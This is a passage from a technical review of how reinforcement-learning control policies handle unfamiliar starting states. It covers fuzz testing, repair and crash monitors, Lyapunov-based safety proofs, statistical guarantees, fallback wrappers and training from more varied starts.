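In CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes formed only 2.0 clusters of behaviour on average, compared with 6.2 for random testing and 10.4 for the generative method. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz had the most clusters of behaviour, with 16.4, but random testing was close behind with 15.8. SeqDivFuzz found the fewest crashes there but under the widest range of conditions, with 8.0 clusters of conditions compared with 2.0 for every other method. Its result varied greatly between runs.

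The starting states that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods, so running two different fuzzers may reveal more crashes than running one for twice as long.

### Does training on the crashes repair the policy?

Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent on 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from normal rollouts, with extra weight on the crashes. They made a separate repaired agent from each method's crashes, then ran all the fuzzers again. The table shows how the number of crashes changed and the failure rate in the original 1,000 random tests, which was 1.6% before the repair.

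| Source of the crashes | Crashes found by the same method | Crashes found by random testing | Failure rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | 2.6% |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | 1.3% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | 1.7% |
| Generative method | −14.1% | +27.6% | 1.3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | 1.6% |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | 1.9% |

The repair with QDFuzz's crashes looks the most successful when QDFuzz does the retesting, but random testing found 15.1% more crashes in the repaired agent than in the original. Pang and colleagues had earlier reported that a repair cut the crashes of an aircraft collision-avoidance network from 139 to 29, but they also retested with the fuzzer that had supplied the training data. Only the repair with SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number of crashes found by all six methods, by 2.0% to 79.5%, even though SeqDivFuzz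 had found only 85 crashes before the repair.

The failure rates in the last column are too uncertain to rank the repairs, because a change from 1.6% to 1.9% is only three more failures in 1,000 tests. Repair may also replace old failures with new ones. Kang and colleagues report that 1.5% of the tests were new failures after the QDFuzz repair. If this is a share of all 1,000 tests, 15 of the 19 failures after the repair were new, and the repair fixed 12 of the original 16.

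### Monitors that recognise a coming crash

The crashes can also serve as training data for a monitor, a separate network that watches the policy and raises an alarm. Kang and colleagues trained monitors for BipedalWalker on 25-step stretches of observations and actions, taken either from just before a crash or from a random point in a successful rollout. Each monitor classified crashes found by all six methods. Accuracy ranged from 93% to 100% and was at least 95% in 29 of the 36 combinations of training and test method, so a monitor trained on one method's crashes usually recognised those of the others.

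Accuracy in use would probably be lower. In the monitors' data, 30% of the stretches led to a crash, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 70% accurate. In normal operation, only 1.6% of rollouts crash. Many of the monitors had a false alarm rate of about 0.24% per stretch, and a 300-step rollout contains 12 stretches. If the errors are independent, about 2.8% of successful rollouts would set off a false alarm, so most alarms would be false even if the monitor caught every crash.

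The test also doesn't show whether the alarm would come early enough. BipedalWalker runs at 50 steps per second, so the 25 steps before a crash are its last half-second, when the robot may already be falling. A more demanding test would measure how accuracy changes when the stretch ends one or two seconds before the crash.

### Why the number of crashes is not a failure rate

In CARLA, 15.19% of MDPFuzz's rollouts counted as crashes, compared with 6.61% when random testing was used on the same policy. MDPFuzz's rate is higher because it is designed to return to conditions where the policy does badly. Only the random-testing rate estimates how often the policy fails, and it applies only to the mix of conditions the tester sampled from. Correcting MDPFuzz's rate would require knowing how likely it was to try each starting state, and that probability changes whenever its pool of starting states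 changes.

Fuzzing can give developers examples of failure to study, but a tester who needs the probability of failure has to estimate it separately by random sampling. In their 2023 review, Mazouni and colleagues describe one such approach, statistical model checking, which simulates the policy many times to estimate how often it breaks a given rule and how far off that estimate is likely to be.

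A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. The earlier limit of 1% on the failure rate, after 299 rollouts without a failure, holds only for independent random rollouts. In fuzzing, each start depends on earlier results, and the search may never reach some parts of the range. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that MDPFuzz cannot find every start that leads to a crash. For one BipedalWalker agent, SeqDivFuzz found 97 crashes while MDPFuzz found nearly 12,000, so a search can miss almost all of the failures.

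## Can a safe set of starting states be proved rather than sampled?

A proof can cover every starting state in a set, including those that random tests and searches would miss. So far, such proofs exist mainly for small systems with known equations and for controllers trained to be easy to check. For larger systems, developers use statistical guarantees or restrict the learned policy's actions.

### A proof in one variable

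In the earlier system x′ = 1.2x + u, the push u is at most 0.1 in either direction, and no policy can recover from beyond 0.5. Suppose the controller chooses u = −0.7x, cut off at the 0.1 limit, and training starts lie between −0.1 and 0.1. From these starts, the controller halves x at every step. The cut-off applies only when x is more than about 0.143 from zero, so training never tests the controller when its push is cut off.

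Let V(x) = x². For positive x up to 0.143, the next state is 0.5x, so V falls by three quarters. For larger x, the next state is 1.2x − 0.1, which is smaller than x exactly when x is below 0.5. Negative states behave the same way. So V falls at every step from any non-zero start with |x| below 0.5, and the state can't leave this range because that would require V to rise. All these starts lead to zero. The proven set extends five times as far as the training region, and the proof needed no rollouts.

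The calculation also distinguishes between policies with identical training records. If the controller stopped pushing beyond 0.3, V would rise there, and the proof would cover only starts up to 0.3.

### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

V is a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy measure that reaches its minimum at the target. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, defines the region of attraction as the set of all starts x₀ from which the state approaches the target x⋆ as time goes on:

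φ(t, x₀) → x⋆ as t → ∞,

where φ(t, x₀) is the state at time t. A Lyapunov function certifies part of this region. The certified part is usually a level set S, which contains all states in a chosen box B where V(x) is below some threshold ρ. The proof requires:

- V(x⋆) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in B.
- V(x′) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x) for every x in S, where x′ is the next state and κ is a positive number.
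- x′ stays in B.

The second condition makes V shrink by at least a fixed percentage per step, so V can't level off above zero. The second and third conditions together make S forward invariant, meaning a trajectory that starts in S never leaves it.

Forward invariance connects stability to safety. Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024) point out in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* that a system can eventually settle at its target and still stray far from it on the way. If the one-variable system must never go beyond 0.3, the tester can set ρ = 0.09, and the proof then covers both safety and stability for starts below 0.3.

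### Finding and checking a certificate for a neural network

With a neural controller, V is usually a second neural network, and the two are trained together. Wang and colleagues design V to be positive away from the target whatever its weights are, so only the condition that V falls needs checking. Their solver searches for the state where this condition is violated most. If there is no violation, the certificate is valid. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the violation. The search is exact because the networks and the model of the system are all piecewise linear.

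For smooth systems, a verifier can instead calculate an upper bound on the worst violation in a box of states. If the bound rules out a violation, every state in the box is proved safe. If not, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part, a method called branch-and-bound.

The one-variable system shows why some boxes need more splitting. For a stretch from a to b above 0.143, the largest next state is 1.2b − 0.1 and the smallest current state is a. V must fall on the whole stretch if

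1.2b − 0.1 < a.

A stretch that begins at 0.2 can be almost 0.05 long, but one that begins at 0.4 can be only about 0.017 long, and one that begins at 0.49 can be only 0.0017 long. The closer the verifier gets to the true boundary, the more stretches it has to check.

This method fails around the target. On any stretch that contains zero, the smallest current V is zero and the largest next V is positive, so the test never passes, however short the stretch. Some earlier methods skipped a small zone around the target. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, warn that this can certify controllers that don't stabilise the system. For a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) covers this zone with a separate check that uses a linear approximation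 of the system.

Removing counterexamples one by one can also leave networks that are slow to verify. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore train directly on the calculated limits for boxes of states and split the difficult boxes during training. They also reward a large certified set, because training could otherwise satisfy every condition by shrinking the set to almost nothing.

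This training requires the system's equations and uses no reward, so it isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. A tester can keep a finished reinforcement-learning policy fixed and train only V, but that policy wasn't trained to be easy to verify.

### How large are the certified sets?

The table shows results from Shi and colleagues. The third column is the certified volume as a share of the box they searched. The fourth is the share of each axis that a smaller box with the certified volume would cover.

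| System | State variables | Share of the box certified | Equivalent share of each axis | Boxes visited by the verifier | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 88% | 94% | 12 | 1.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 8.4% | 54% | 17,940 | 2.7 s |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.0% | 46% | 154 million | 49 s |
| The same type of quadrotor, with an estimated state | 8 | 0.11% | 43% | 2.7 billion | 0.8 h |

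The certified share of the test box falls steeply with dimension, mostly for the same geometric reason that the training region is a tiny part of a widened box. The equivalent share of each axis falls much more slowly. Neither share measures how much of the solvable set is certified, because some starts in the box may be unsolvable.

A more serious obstacle is that the number of boxes multiplies as state variables are added. Progress has been rapid, since an earlier method took 8.9 hours to verify a region 164 times smaller for the largest system. But the Humanoid robot from the relay tests has 17 motorized joints, whose angles and speeds alone make 34 state variables. Splitting the range of each variable in half once would produce 17 billion boxes. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that verification by branch-and-bound can become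 intractable as the number of state variables grows.

### Why good starting states are left out

A start outside the certified set may still be in the region of attraction. One reason is that the proof requires V to fall at a minimum rate. In the one-variable system, requiring a fall of at least 10% per step limits the proof to starts up to 0.398, although the controller succeeds from any start below 0.5.

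The shape of V also affects how much of the region of attraction can be proved safe, even when the controller stays the same. For example, if a second, independent variable y follows the same rule but has a push limit of 0.2, the controller can recover from |y| below 1, and the true region of attraction is a rectangle 1 wide and 2 high. If V = x² + y², its level sets are circles, and the largest one that fits covers 39% of the rectangle. If V = 4x² + y², the level sets are ellipses, and the largest one covers 79%. If V is the larger of 2|x| and |y|, the proof covers the whole rectangle.

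The iron-ball study found a similar gap, with V falling on a larger set than the one certified. According to the study, this suggests that the true region of attraction is larger too. It doesn't prove it, because a state outside the certified level set could move to a place where V rises.

A failed proof is weak evidence against a controller, because the starting state may be unsafe, V may have the wrong shape, or the verifier may have run out of time. Rollouts from just outside the certified set can help distinguish these cases.

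### What the proofs assume

The proofs apply to a mathematical model, and small errors in the model can move the boundary of the safe set. If x really grows by 25% per step instead of 20%, the controller can recover only from starts below 0.4. A start at 0.45 is inside the set proved safe for the original model, but it moves to 0.4625 and then escapes.

Disturbances have a similar effect. If an outside force can shift x by up to 0.02 per step, the guaranteed region again shrinks to 0.4, and the controller can only keep x within 0.04 of zero. A robust certificate allows for such forces, but it requires a known upper limit on their size and doesn't cover forces above that limit. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* reports tests on six simulated systems under disturbances with a known upper limit.

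The controller also has to know its state. A measurement error of 0.02 hardly matters near 0.5, because the controller pushes as hard as it can anyway. But if x is 0.45 and the sensor reads 0.05, the controller pushes too weakly and x moves to 0.505, from which the controller can't bring it back. In the last row of their table, Shi and colleagues account for errors in estimating the state by adding them to the state variables, which makes the problem larger.

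A learned model adds another source of error. Wang and colleagues represent the system by a neural network, so their proof is exact for that network but not necessarily for the machine it models. Lu and colleagues describe correcting for this by requiring V to fall by an extra margin larger than the model's error. Choosing the margin requires an upper bound on that error. Model error mattered in the earlier cart experiments, where a controller trained on a simplified model often failed to balance the real pole.

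### What "99.9% confidence" refers to

When a proof isn't feasible, a tester can still give a statistical guarantee. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) did this for a simulated car that must drive around obstacles to a target. The car's state is its position and heading.

One study calculated a chain of sets along a car's planned route. From any state in one set, some allowed command takes the car into the next set, despite small disturbances. The first set is therefore proven to contain only solvable starts. The study then trained a neural controller to steer towards the middle of each successive set. The proof doesn't cover this controller, because it shows only that a suitable command exists, not that the network will output one.

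They ran the controller 1,000 times from random starts in the first set, and every run avoided the obstacles and reached the target. They then enlarged the set by 10%, 20% and 30% and ran 1,000 tests from each larger set, again without a failure. For every set, they report 99.9% confidence that a future run will be safe.

The figure comes from conformal prediction, a method based on ranking. Each run is scored by how far it strayed outside its safe limits, and a run that stayed within them scores 0. If 1,001 runs are drawn in the same way, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the last one scores worse than all the others is at most 1 in 1,001. The first 1,000 runs all scored 0, so the next run has at most this chance of leaving its safe limits.

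The 99.9% is the probability that one new run stays within the limit set by the test, averaged over all possible sets of 1,000 test runs. It does not mean that every state in the starting set is safe, or that we can be 99.9% sure the failure rate is below 0.1%. By the earlier calculation for tests without failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 0.7% at 99.9% confidence.

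The enlarged sets also include the original one. In three dimensions, only about 25% of the starts in the set enlarged by 10% are outside the original, compared with about 55% for the set enlarged by 30%. The test of the 10% enlargement therefore included about 250 new starts, so the failure rate outside the original set could be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence.

The guarantee applies only if future starts and disturbances are drawn the same way as in the test. A car that usually starts near the edge of the set could fail much more often than average. However, the random disturbances in the test were up to three times the stated limit, which makes the clean results more impressive.

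Xu and colleagues also give an example of how conservative the calculated sets are. From one start outside the first set, a standard controller that relies on the sets couldn't find a command that led into the next set, but the neural controller drove the car safely to the target.

### Letting the policy choose only among safe controllers

Another approach is to prove safety for a small collection of controllers and let reinforcement learning choose between them. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated quadcopter that has to fly to a point and hover. The agent picks from a table of gains rather than controlling the motors directly. Gains are numbers that set how strongly a conventional controller reacts to each kind of error. Every entry in the table gives a stable controller, so the agent should be able to explore without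 risk.

None of the four policies broke a safety limit in 40 rollouts each, even when the gains were picked at random. The trained policy had a higher average return than random choice (−1,873 versus −2,353) and switched gains far less often (about 27 times per rollout versus about 987). All four policies used the same table, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance the agent loses by not controlling the motors itself.

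However, the proof gives each set of gains its own Lyapunov function, which only shows that the quadcopter is safe if the gains stay fixed. Switching between controllers can make a system unstable even if each one is stable on its own. For example, suppose controller A turns the state (x, y) into (2y, 0), and controller B turns it into (0, 2x). Either one alone brings every state to zero within two steps. But if they alternate from (1, 0), starting with B, the state goes to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and keeps growing.

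A single Lyapunov function that decreases under every controller would rule this out. A long enough minimum time between switches can also help. Tsai and colleagues impose a minimum time, but their proof doesn't use it. The random-choice test is encouraging because it switches so often, but 40 rollouts without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of several percent. The proof also assumes an exact model and unlimited thrust, whereas in the one-variable system the boundary at 0.5 exists because the push is limited.

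### Falling back on a trusted controller

A wrapper leaves the learned policy unrestricted but sometimes overrules it. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a learned policy with a fallback controller that is known to reach the goal, though perhaps inefficiently.

The wrapper lets the learned policy act when the policy's estimate of future reward from the current state exceeds the previous record by at least a fixed amount. Otherwise the fallback acts, except that the wrapper sometimes picks the policy at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. Because the estimate has an upper limit, it can exceed the record by that amount only finitely many times, and the random picks also stop eventually. After that, only the fallback acts, so the system reaches the goal with at least the probability that the fallback guarantees.

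The table gives the average return and the share of 100 runs that ended at the goal. The wrapper is in its most cautious setting, without random turns.

| Task and learned policy | Fallback alone | Learned policy alone | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, well trained | −373, 100% | −341, 77% | −215, 100% |
| Cart-pole swing-up, well trained | −763, 100% | −625, 92% | −665, 100% |
| Underwater vehicle, well trained | −660, 100% | −539, 100% | −560, 100% |
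| Underwater vehicle, poorly trained | −660, 100% | −5,824, 5% | −1,148, 100% |

On the pendulum, the wrapper had a better return than either controller alone. With the poorly trained underwater policy, the wrapper still reached the goal every time, but its return was much worse than the fallback's alone.

The theorem concerns only what happens eventually and sets no time limit. In a fourth task, a robot can collect a treasure on the way to its goal. With a well-trained policy and a setting that gave it many random turns, only 6% of runs were at the goal after 1,000 steps, even though the theorem applies to that setting.

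It also makes the strong assumption that the fallback works from every state. In the one-variable system, the controller u = −0.7x works well as a fallback below 0.5. If a learned policy pushes the wrong way at 0.45, the state jumps to 0.64 and the fallback can't bring it back. A developer would need to certify the fallback's region of attraction and stop the learned policy from pushing the state out of it. Malaniya and colleagues note that their wrapper does not prevent violations of safety limits.

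### Using a certificate as a score

*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) uses a certificate to compare agents instead of proving them safe. The tasks come in numbered series in which the start, the goal or both shift by a regular amount from one task to the next. In one series, a robot arm must reach the same point from starting positions further and further along a line, so the later tasks test extrapolation to new starts.

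A planner supplies example runs for the first four or five tasks. A neural network then learns a function C(s, i) of the state s and the task number i. C should be non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It should fall at every step until the goal and be lower in each task than in the one before. The researchers run each agent on 6 or 15 later tasks and count the steps that break these conditions.

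They compared several kinds of reinforcement-learning methods and report that those with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. They describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient. The correlation arises partly because every step after a collision counts as a violation. In the car task, an episode lasts 30 steps, so a car that crashes at step 3 has a violation rate of at least 90%.

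A high violation rate doesn't prove that an agent failed, because some violations may be errors in the certificate function. The function learned to measure progress from the planner's routes, so an agent that takes a successful detour may break its conditions. The function also has to extrapolate to later tasks that weren't in its training data. Its values must keep falling from task to task without becoming negative, which leaves a smaller range of values for each later task.

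The score could still help testers find the step at which an agent stopped making progress, which they can't learn from a success rate. To check whether the score also predicts failure, testers could count only violations that occur before any collision and see whether these distinguish the runs that later fail from those that succeed. Testers would also need to compare the score with a simpler measure, such as whether the distance to the goal is shrinking.

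## Does training from more varied starting states solve the problem?

Training from more varied starting states helps in most published experiments, sometimes by a lot, but it doesn't solve the problem. The benefit depends on which states the developer adds, and in one study a wider range of starts coincided with a drop in success rate from 60% to 16%. Even when a wider range helps, the policy may still fail on starting states outside it.

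### Drawing starts from a wider range

In 2017, Rajeswaran and colleagues criticised the usual practice of training from a narrow range of starting states and tried training from more varied ones. The resulting policies generalised better and could recover from large pushes in the middle of a run. These policies were very simple, and some were linear functions of the state.

Reda and colleagues found that training from a wider range of starting states gave a more robust final policy, but training needed more experience and ended with a lower reward. Some of the lower reward may reflect harder starts, from which even a perfect policy would earn less. The policy also gets less practice starting from the original region. With the quadcopter's twelve ranges doubled, as in the earlier example, only about one in 4,096 training starts would fall there.

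A wider range of starting states also includes impossible and unsolvable ones. Several methods avoid most of these by starting training episodes from states that an agent has reached.

### Restarting from an agent's earlier states

To reduce the falls they had seen in relay evaluation, where a policy takes over from another agent mid-run, Lan and colleagues trained up to 16 extra SAC agents and began about nine in ten of a new agent's training episodes from states in those agents' better runs. With 16 extra agents, the new agent's failure rate in Humanoid, on states from SAC agents not used in its training, was 13.2%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary SAC. But extra starting states can do harm if they all come from one narrow source. With only one extra agent, the failure rate was 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that agent's runs.

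Training 16 extra agents is also expensive. Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA) uses the agent's own past instead:

1. The program scores each state that the agent passes through by adding up the next 50 rewards.
2. It stores the state if the score is among the best in the latest batch. A high score is evidence that the agent could carry on from there. The return of the whole run would be a worse guide, because the agent may do well at first and then fall while trying out a bad action.
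3. Some training episodes begin as usual. For the others, the program draws five stored states at random, leaving out any whose score is now too low by the standards of the improved agent.
4. It starts the episode from whichever of the five has the lowest Q-value, which is the state where the agent expects the least reward. The episode is short, since agents that fail usually do so soon after taking over.

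The table gives failure rates in relay evaluation. For Walker2d and Hopper, the paper contains two different results for STA.

| Robot, and the agents whose states it starts from | Ordinary SAC | Restarts from 16 other agents | STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Humanoid, PPO | 48.8% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Humanoid, PPO trained against observation errors | 83.8% | 58.1% | 25.2% |
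| Walker2d, SAC | 26.9% | 5.4% | 7.3% or 9.6% |
| Hopper, SAC | 32.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% or 14.1% |

Lan and colleagues describe the improvement as more than threefold in most settings. If the higher figures are correct, the improvement was that large only for Humanoid. STA didn't reduce performance from the normal starts. After three million training steps, its Humanoid agents had an average return of 5,899 from those starts, compared with 5,650 for ordinary SAC agents.

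Choosing restarts by Q-value accounts for much of the gain in Humanoid. When the program restarted from a randomly chosen stored state, the failure rate on SAC agents' states was 19.7%. Restarting from whichever of two stored states had the lower Q-value reduced it to 8.5%, and choosing the lowest of five reduced it to 5.8%. In Hopper, choosing by Q-value made no consistent difference, probably because Q-values there hardly differ between familiar and unfamiliar states.

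STA agents still run in a single posture of their own. They have become better at getting back to it from someone else's.

Simply storing more old experience helped far less. In STA, the current policy acts from the old states and learns from what happens next.

### Why practice on irrelevant states can help or harm

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. They found that training on states the agent can reach but doesn't need for the training task can improve its performance in situations that could never arise in training.

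They illustrate this with a small cross-shaped world where the agent must move from the end of one arm to the centre. Each of four training versions has its own background colour and starting arm. On the best routes, each colour therefore always goes with the same correct move, so the agent can succeed by looking only at the colour. PPO agents learned all four versions perfectly but did not generalise to a white background. If an agent also practises from the other arms in every colour, the colour no longer predicts the move, so the agent has to learn to use its position. Agents trained this way could handle the white background.

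The harm comes from how many agents learn values. For an action a in state s, a method such as DQN adjusts its estimate towards the target

R(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would choose there, and γ is a number slightly below 1. An exploring agent often does something other than a′, so Q(s′, a′) may be little more than a guess. Suppose γ is 0.9, there is no immediate reward, and the true value of Q(s′, a′) is 1. If the network guesses 0.4, the target is 0.36 when it should be 0.9, and the error then spreads to the states before s. To fit such wrong targets, the network may pick up new false patterns.

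Weltevrede and colleagues measured both effects in Four Rooms, a grid world where the agent must reach a goal through doorways. They trained DQN agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 others, with 20 training runs per method. Adding a small share of random moves to the agents' stored experience left the training score almost unchanged and slightly improved the test score, but increased the average error in the value estimates.

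Their own method, Explore-Go, is designed to get the benefit without the errors. Each training episode begins with a random number of steps in which the agent explores and ignores the reward. The state it reaches becomes the start of the real episode, and the agent trains only on what follows. Because it tries to solve the task from that state, its value estimates there become more accurate.

Explore-Go improved the test scores of both DQN and PPO, although PPO's training score got worse. The comparison included the exploration steps, so the Explore-Go agents learned from less data than the others. Another method, which kept exploring throughout training, covered more of the possible states and actions but had less accurate values and generalised less well than Explore-Go. This supports the idea that accurate values matter as well as coverage, though Weltevrede and colleagues say that their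 results don't fully separate the two effects.

The evidence applies only partly to new starting positions. Every test layout in Four Rooms has a combination of doorways and goal that was absent from training, so the tests mostly measure how agents cope with new mazes and goals. Explore-Go does have a practical advantage over STA because its agent moves to its new starting state, while STA needs a simulator that can place the robot directly in a stored state.

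### Letting tests decide where training restarts

A developer can also test the policy during training and give it more practice where it does badly. *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart* (Müller, 2022) builds on a method by Gros and colleagues that divides the starting states into regions. At regular intervals, the program runs the policy many times from each region (a form of statistical model checking), then concentrates training on the regions with the worst results.

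This works only if the task's normal starts cover much of the state space. If a car always starts on the same line, the program never evaluates the policy from halfway round the track. Müller therefore stores some of the states the car visits and uses them to define extra regions. The program also adjusts how often it uses these regions, so that the policy doesn't get worse at driving from the normal starting line. Müller reports high safety in a simple racing game, both from the normal starts and from various other states.

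A region can have the worst results because no policy could succeed from it. In the earlier system x′ = 1.2x + u, where the push u is at most 0.1, every policy fails from starts between 0.5 and 0.6. If a program always favoured the worst region, it would keep starting the policy there, and the policy would learn nothing useful.

Eniser, Lin and colleagues guard against this in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* with the easier-version check described earlier. If the policy earns less reward from the easier of two states in every repeated run, the program adds the easier state to a list of faults and starts some later training episodes from it.

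The chance of starting from a known fault is

p = α(1 − Δ),

where Δ is the average change in reward from one episode to the next, after dividing all rewards by the largest, and α sets the upper limit. For example, rewards of 10, 8 and 10 give Δ = 0.2. With α = 0.5, the program then begins 40% of episodes from known faults. When rewards jump around, it returns to more normal starts.

Compared with ordinary training, this clearly reduced the number of faults in two of six tasks, a lunar lander and a simulated motorway. The results were slightly positive in two more and mixed in the other two. Agents trained this way also reached high rewards somewhat less often. Eniser and colleagues suggest that in hard tasks the policy may forget how to handle normal starts while it practises on the faults, and that it can overfit when there are few faults to practise on.

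The program counted faults in the same pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs that supplied the training starts, so some of the improvement may be specific to those states. The retests after repairs with fuzzing failures had the same problem.

### When wider training made a controller worse

The clearest warning comes from a simulated human body that must balance using 18 muscles. In *Characterization of Human Balance through a Reinforcement Learning-based Muscle Controller*, Akbaş, Mummolo and Zhou (2023) used PPO to train controllers for the body in three ways. They ran each controller from 10,000 starts with random ankle angles and velocities. A run succeeded if the body stayed up for ten seconds without sliding or lifting a foot.

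| Training starts | Success over all test starts | Success inside the area covered by the successful starts |
|---|---|---|
| Random angles, no initial velocity | 59.6% | 98.8% |
| Random angles and velocities | 16.3% | 42.7% |
| Curriculum: random angles first, then random velocities as well | 41.6% | 87.4% |

The controller in the second row was tested on starts from the same kind of distribution as its training starts, so it was interpolating when it failed from five out of six starts. The best controller was extrapolating, because all its training episodes had started at rest. It had probably still passed through many moving states during training, since a body that starts at rest and leaning soon picks up speed.

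A network of this size can represent a much better controller than the one that succeeded from 16.3% of the starts. All three controllers used the same network design, and one of them succeeded from 59.6%. Limited network capacity might still explain some of the failures that all three share.

Unsolvable training starts are a more plausible cause, and Akbaş and colleagues acknowledge that some starts may be unsolvable. But the best controller's result means that at least about 60% of the test starts are solvable, so unsolvable starts can't directly explain a score of 16.3%, though they may have disrupted training. The second controller also failed from more than half of the starts in the area where it sometimes succeeded, so it didn't fail only in extreme cases.

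That leaves the training process itself, including any disturbance from unsolvable starts. Several results point this way:

- The second controller ended its successful runs leaning well forward, with its centre of mass 10.8 cm in front of the ankle instead of the intended 5.1 cm. It may have settled on a poor way of standing.
- The curriculum continued from the best networks of the first method. Training reward improved slightly during this second stage, but success on the test ended 18 points below the first method's.
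- Removing one of two smaller terms from the reward lowered the first method's success to 17.3% or 20.5%, so other changes to training can do as much damage as wider starts.

In the second stage of the curriculum, a controller can earn more reward and still do worse on the test. The reward depends mostly on how closely the body holds its target posture, while the test checks whether the body stays up with its feet in place.

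The paper gives results for only one controller per method, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs. A more informative experiment would repeat each method several times and add a version that trains with random velocities but only from starts that the first controller can solve. If the success rate recovered in that version, unsolvable starts would be the likely cause of the drop.

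### Growing the set of solved starts

A robot can avoid practising on unsolvable starts by learning only from its successes. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a two-part robot-arm policy. A planner generates images of the steps towards a goal, and a controller moves the arm from one image to the next. In each round, the policy tries each start up to five times, and the program keeps the first success. Both parts then learn by imitating the successful runs.

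The tasks come from CALVIN, a simulated table with a drawer, a slider, lights and blocks. In each round, the program collected 150 successful runs per task, of which 100 began where an earlier successful run had ended. For example, the robot might have to push a block while the drawer is still open from the last task. In the main test, the robot has to complete up to five tasks in a row, so every task after the first begins where the previous one finished.

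| Training | First task completed | All five tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations only | 83.9% | 29.2% |
| One round from standard starts only | 88.5% | 15.1% |
| One round from standard starts and earlier end states | 91.2% | 50.7% |

Both kinds of self-training used the same number of runs per task. Practicing only from the standard starts improved the success rate on the first task but almost halved the success rate over five tasks. Narrow fine-tuning similarly made VLA models worse at handling moved objects. Adding the end states improved both success rates. A version that uses more compute, retraining from scratch on all the data after each round, completed all five tasks in 71.3% of attempts after three rounds.

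Grislain and colleagues also report that the set of solved starts grew. They projected the starts onto a two-dimensional map and drew the smallest shape without dents around those from which the policy had succeeded. The shape's area rose 19% over three rounds, from 79.7 to 94.5. This increase is weaker evidence than the success rates. In the version that keeps all its data, each new set contains the old one, so the area could not have shrunk. The shape can also enclose starts from which the policy fails.

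The method can't learn from a start that the policy never solves. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

A policy's chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 67% if it succeeds on 20% of attempts from that starting state, but only 5% if it succeeds on 1%. In a test that began with ten demonstrations per task, average success rose from 15.6% to 72.6% over ten rounds, but the policy made no progress at stacking blocks, where its initial success rate was close to zero. Keeping only the starting states from which the policy succeeds excludes unsolvable ones, but also solvable ones that are still too hard for it.

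### Building symmetry into the policy

Some new starts are mirror images or rotations of familiar ones. A developer can design the policy to treat them alike, so that it doesn't have to practise each version. For the pole on a cart, let f(s) be the push that an ordinary network chooses in state s, where every number is measured from the centre. The policy

u(s) = ½[f(s) − f(−s)]

always gives equal and opposite pushes for leans to the left and to the right. This would prevent the network from learning to handle one side better than the other, as happened with Xu and Tran's real cart.

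Charniak tested the idea in 2020 on the seven-by-seven grids described earlier, using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. One change centred the view on the agent, so that a wall on its left looked the same wherever the agent was. A second change made the network use the same weights for rotated and mirrored views. The table gives the share of test layouts that the agents completed. Every test layout had the goal in a new place.

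| Training layouts | Ordinary view | Agent at the centre | Agent at the centre, with built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 35% | 89% |
| 2 | 20% | 62% | 91% |
| 4 | 26% | 88% | 97% |
| 16 | 28% | 90% | 100% |

Agents with symmetry that trained on one layout did about as well as agents without it that trained on 16. More varied training hardly helped agents with the ordinary view, so how much extra starting states help depends on whether the network can connect them with each other.

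These grids are perfectly symmetrical and have no inner walls. A real machine may have a motor that pulls harder in one direction, and a policy with forced symmetry can't adjust for that. Symmetry also doesn't help with starts more extreme than any in training. A symmetric policy trained on leans of up to 0.1 radians to the right can handle the same leans to the left, but a lean of 0.3 radians in either direction is still outside its training range.

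### Why widening only moves the boundary

In the system x′ = 1.2x + u, all starts below 0.5 are solvable. Suppose a policy trains on starts up to 0.1 and succeeds on starts up to 0.2. A tester tries it on starts from 0.1 to 0.3, and it fails in half of that range. The developer then widens the training region to 0.3, and the new policy succeeds on every start in the same test. But all the test starts are now inside the training region, so the test now measures only interpolation. Only starts between 0.3 and 0.5 can show how well the new policy extrapolates.

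Suppose the new policy succeeds on starts up to 0.4. It is clearly more useful than the old policy, but both succeed up to 0.1 beyond their training ranges, so widening the range has not made the policy better at extrapolating. If the new policy succeeded only up to 0.32, it would still cover more starts than the old one but would extrapolate less far.

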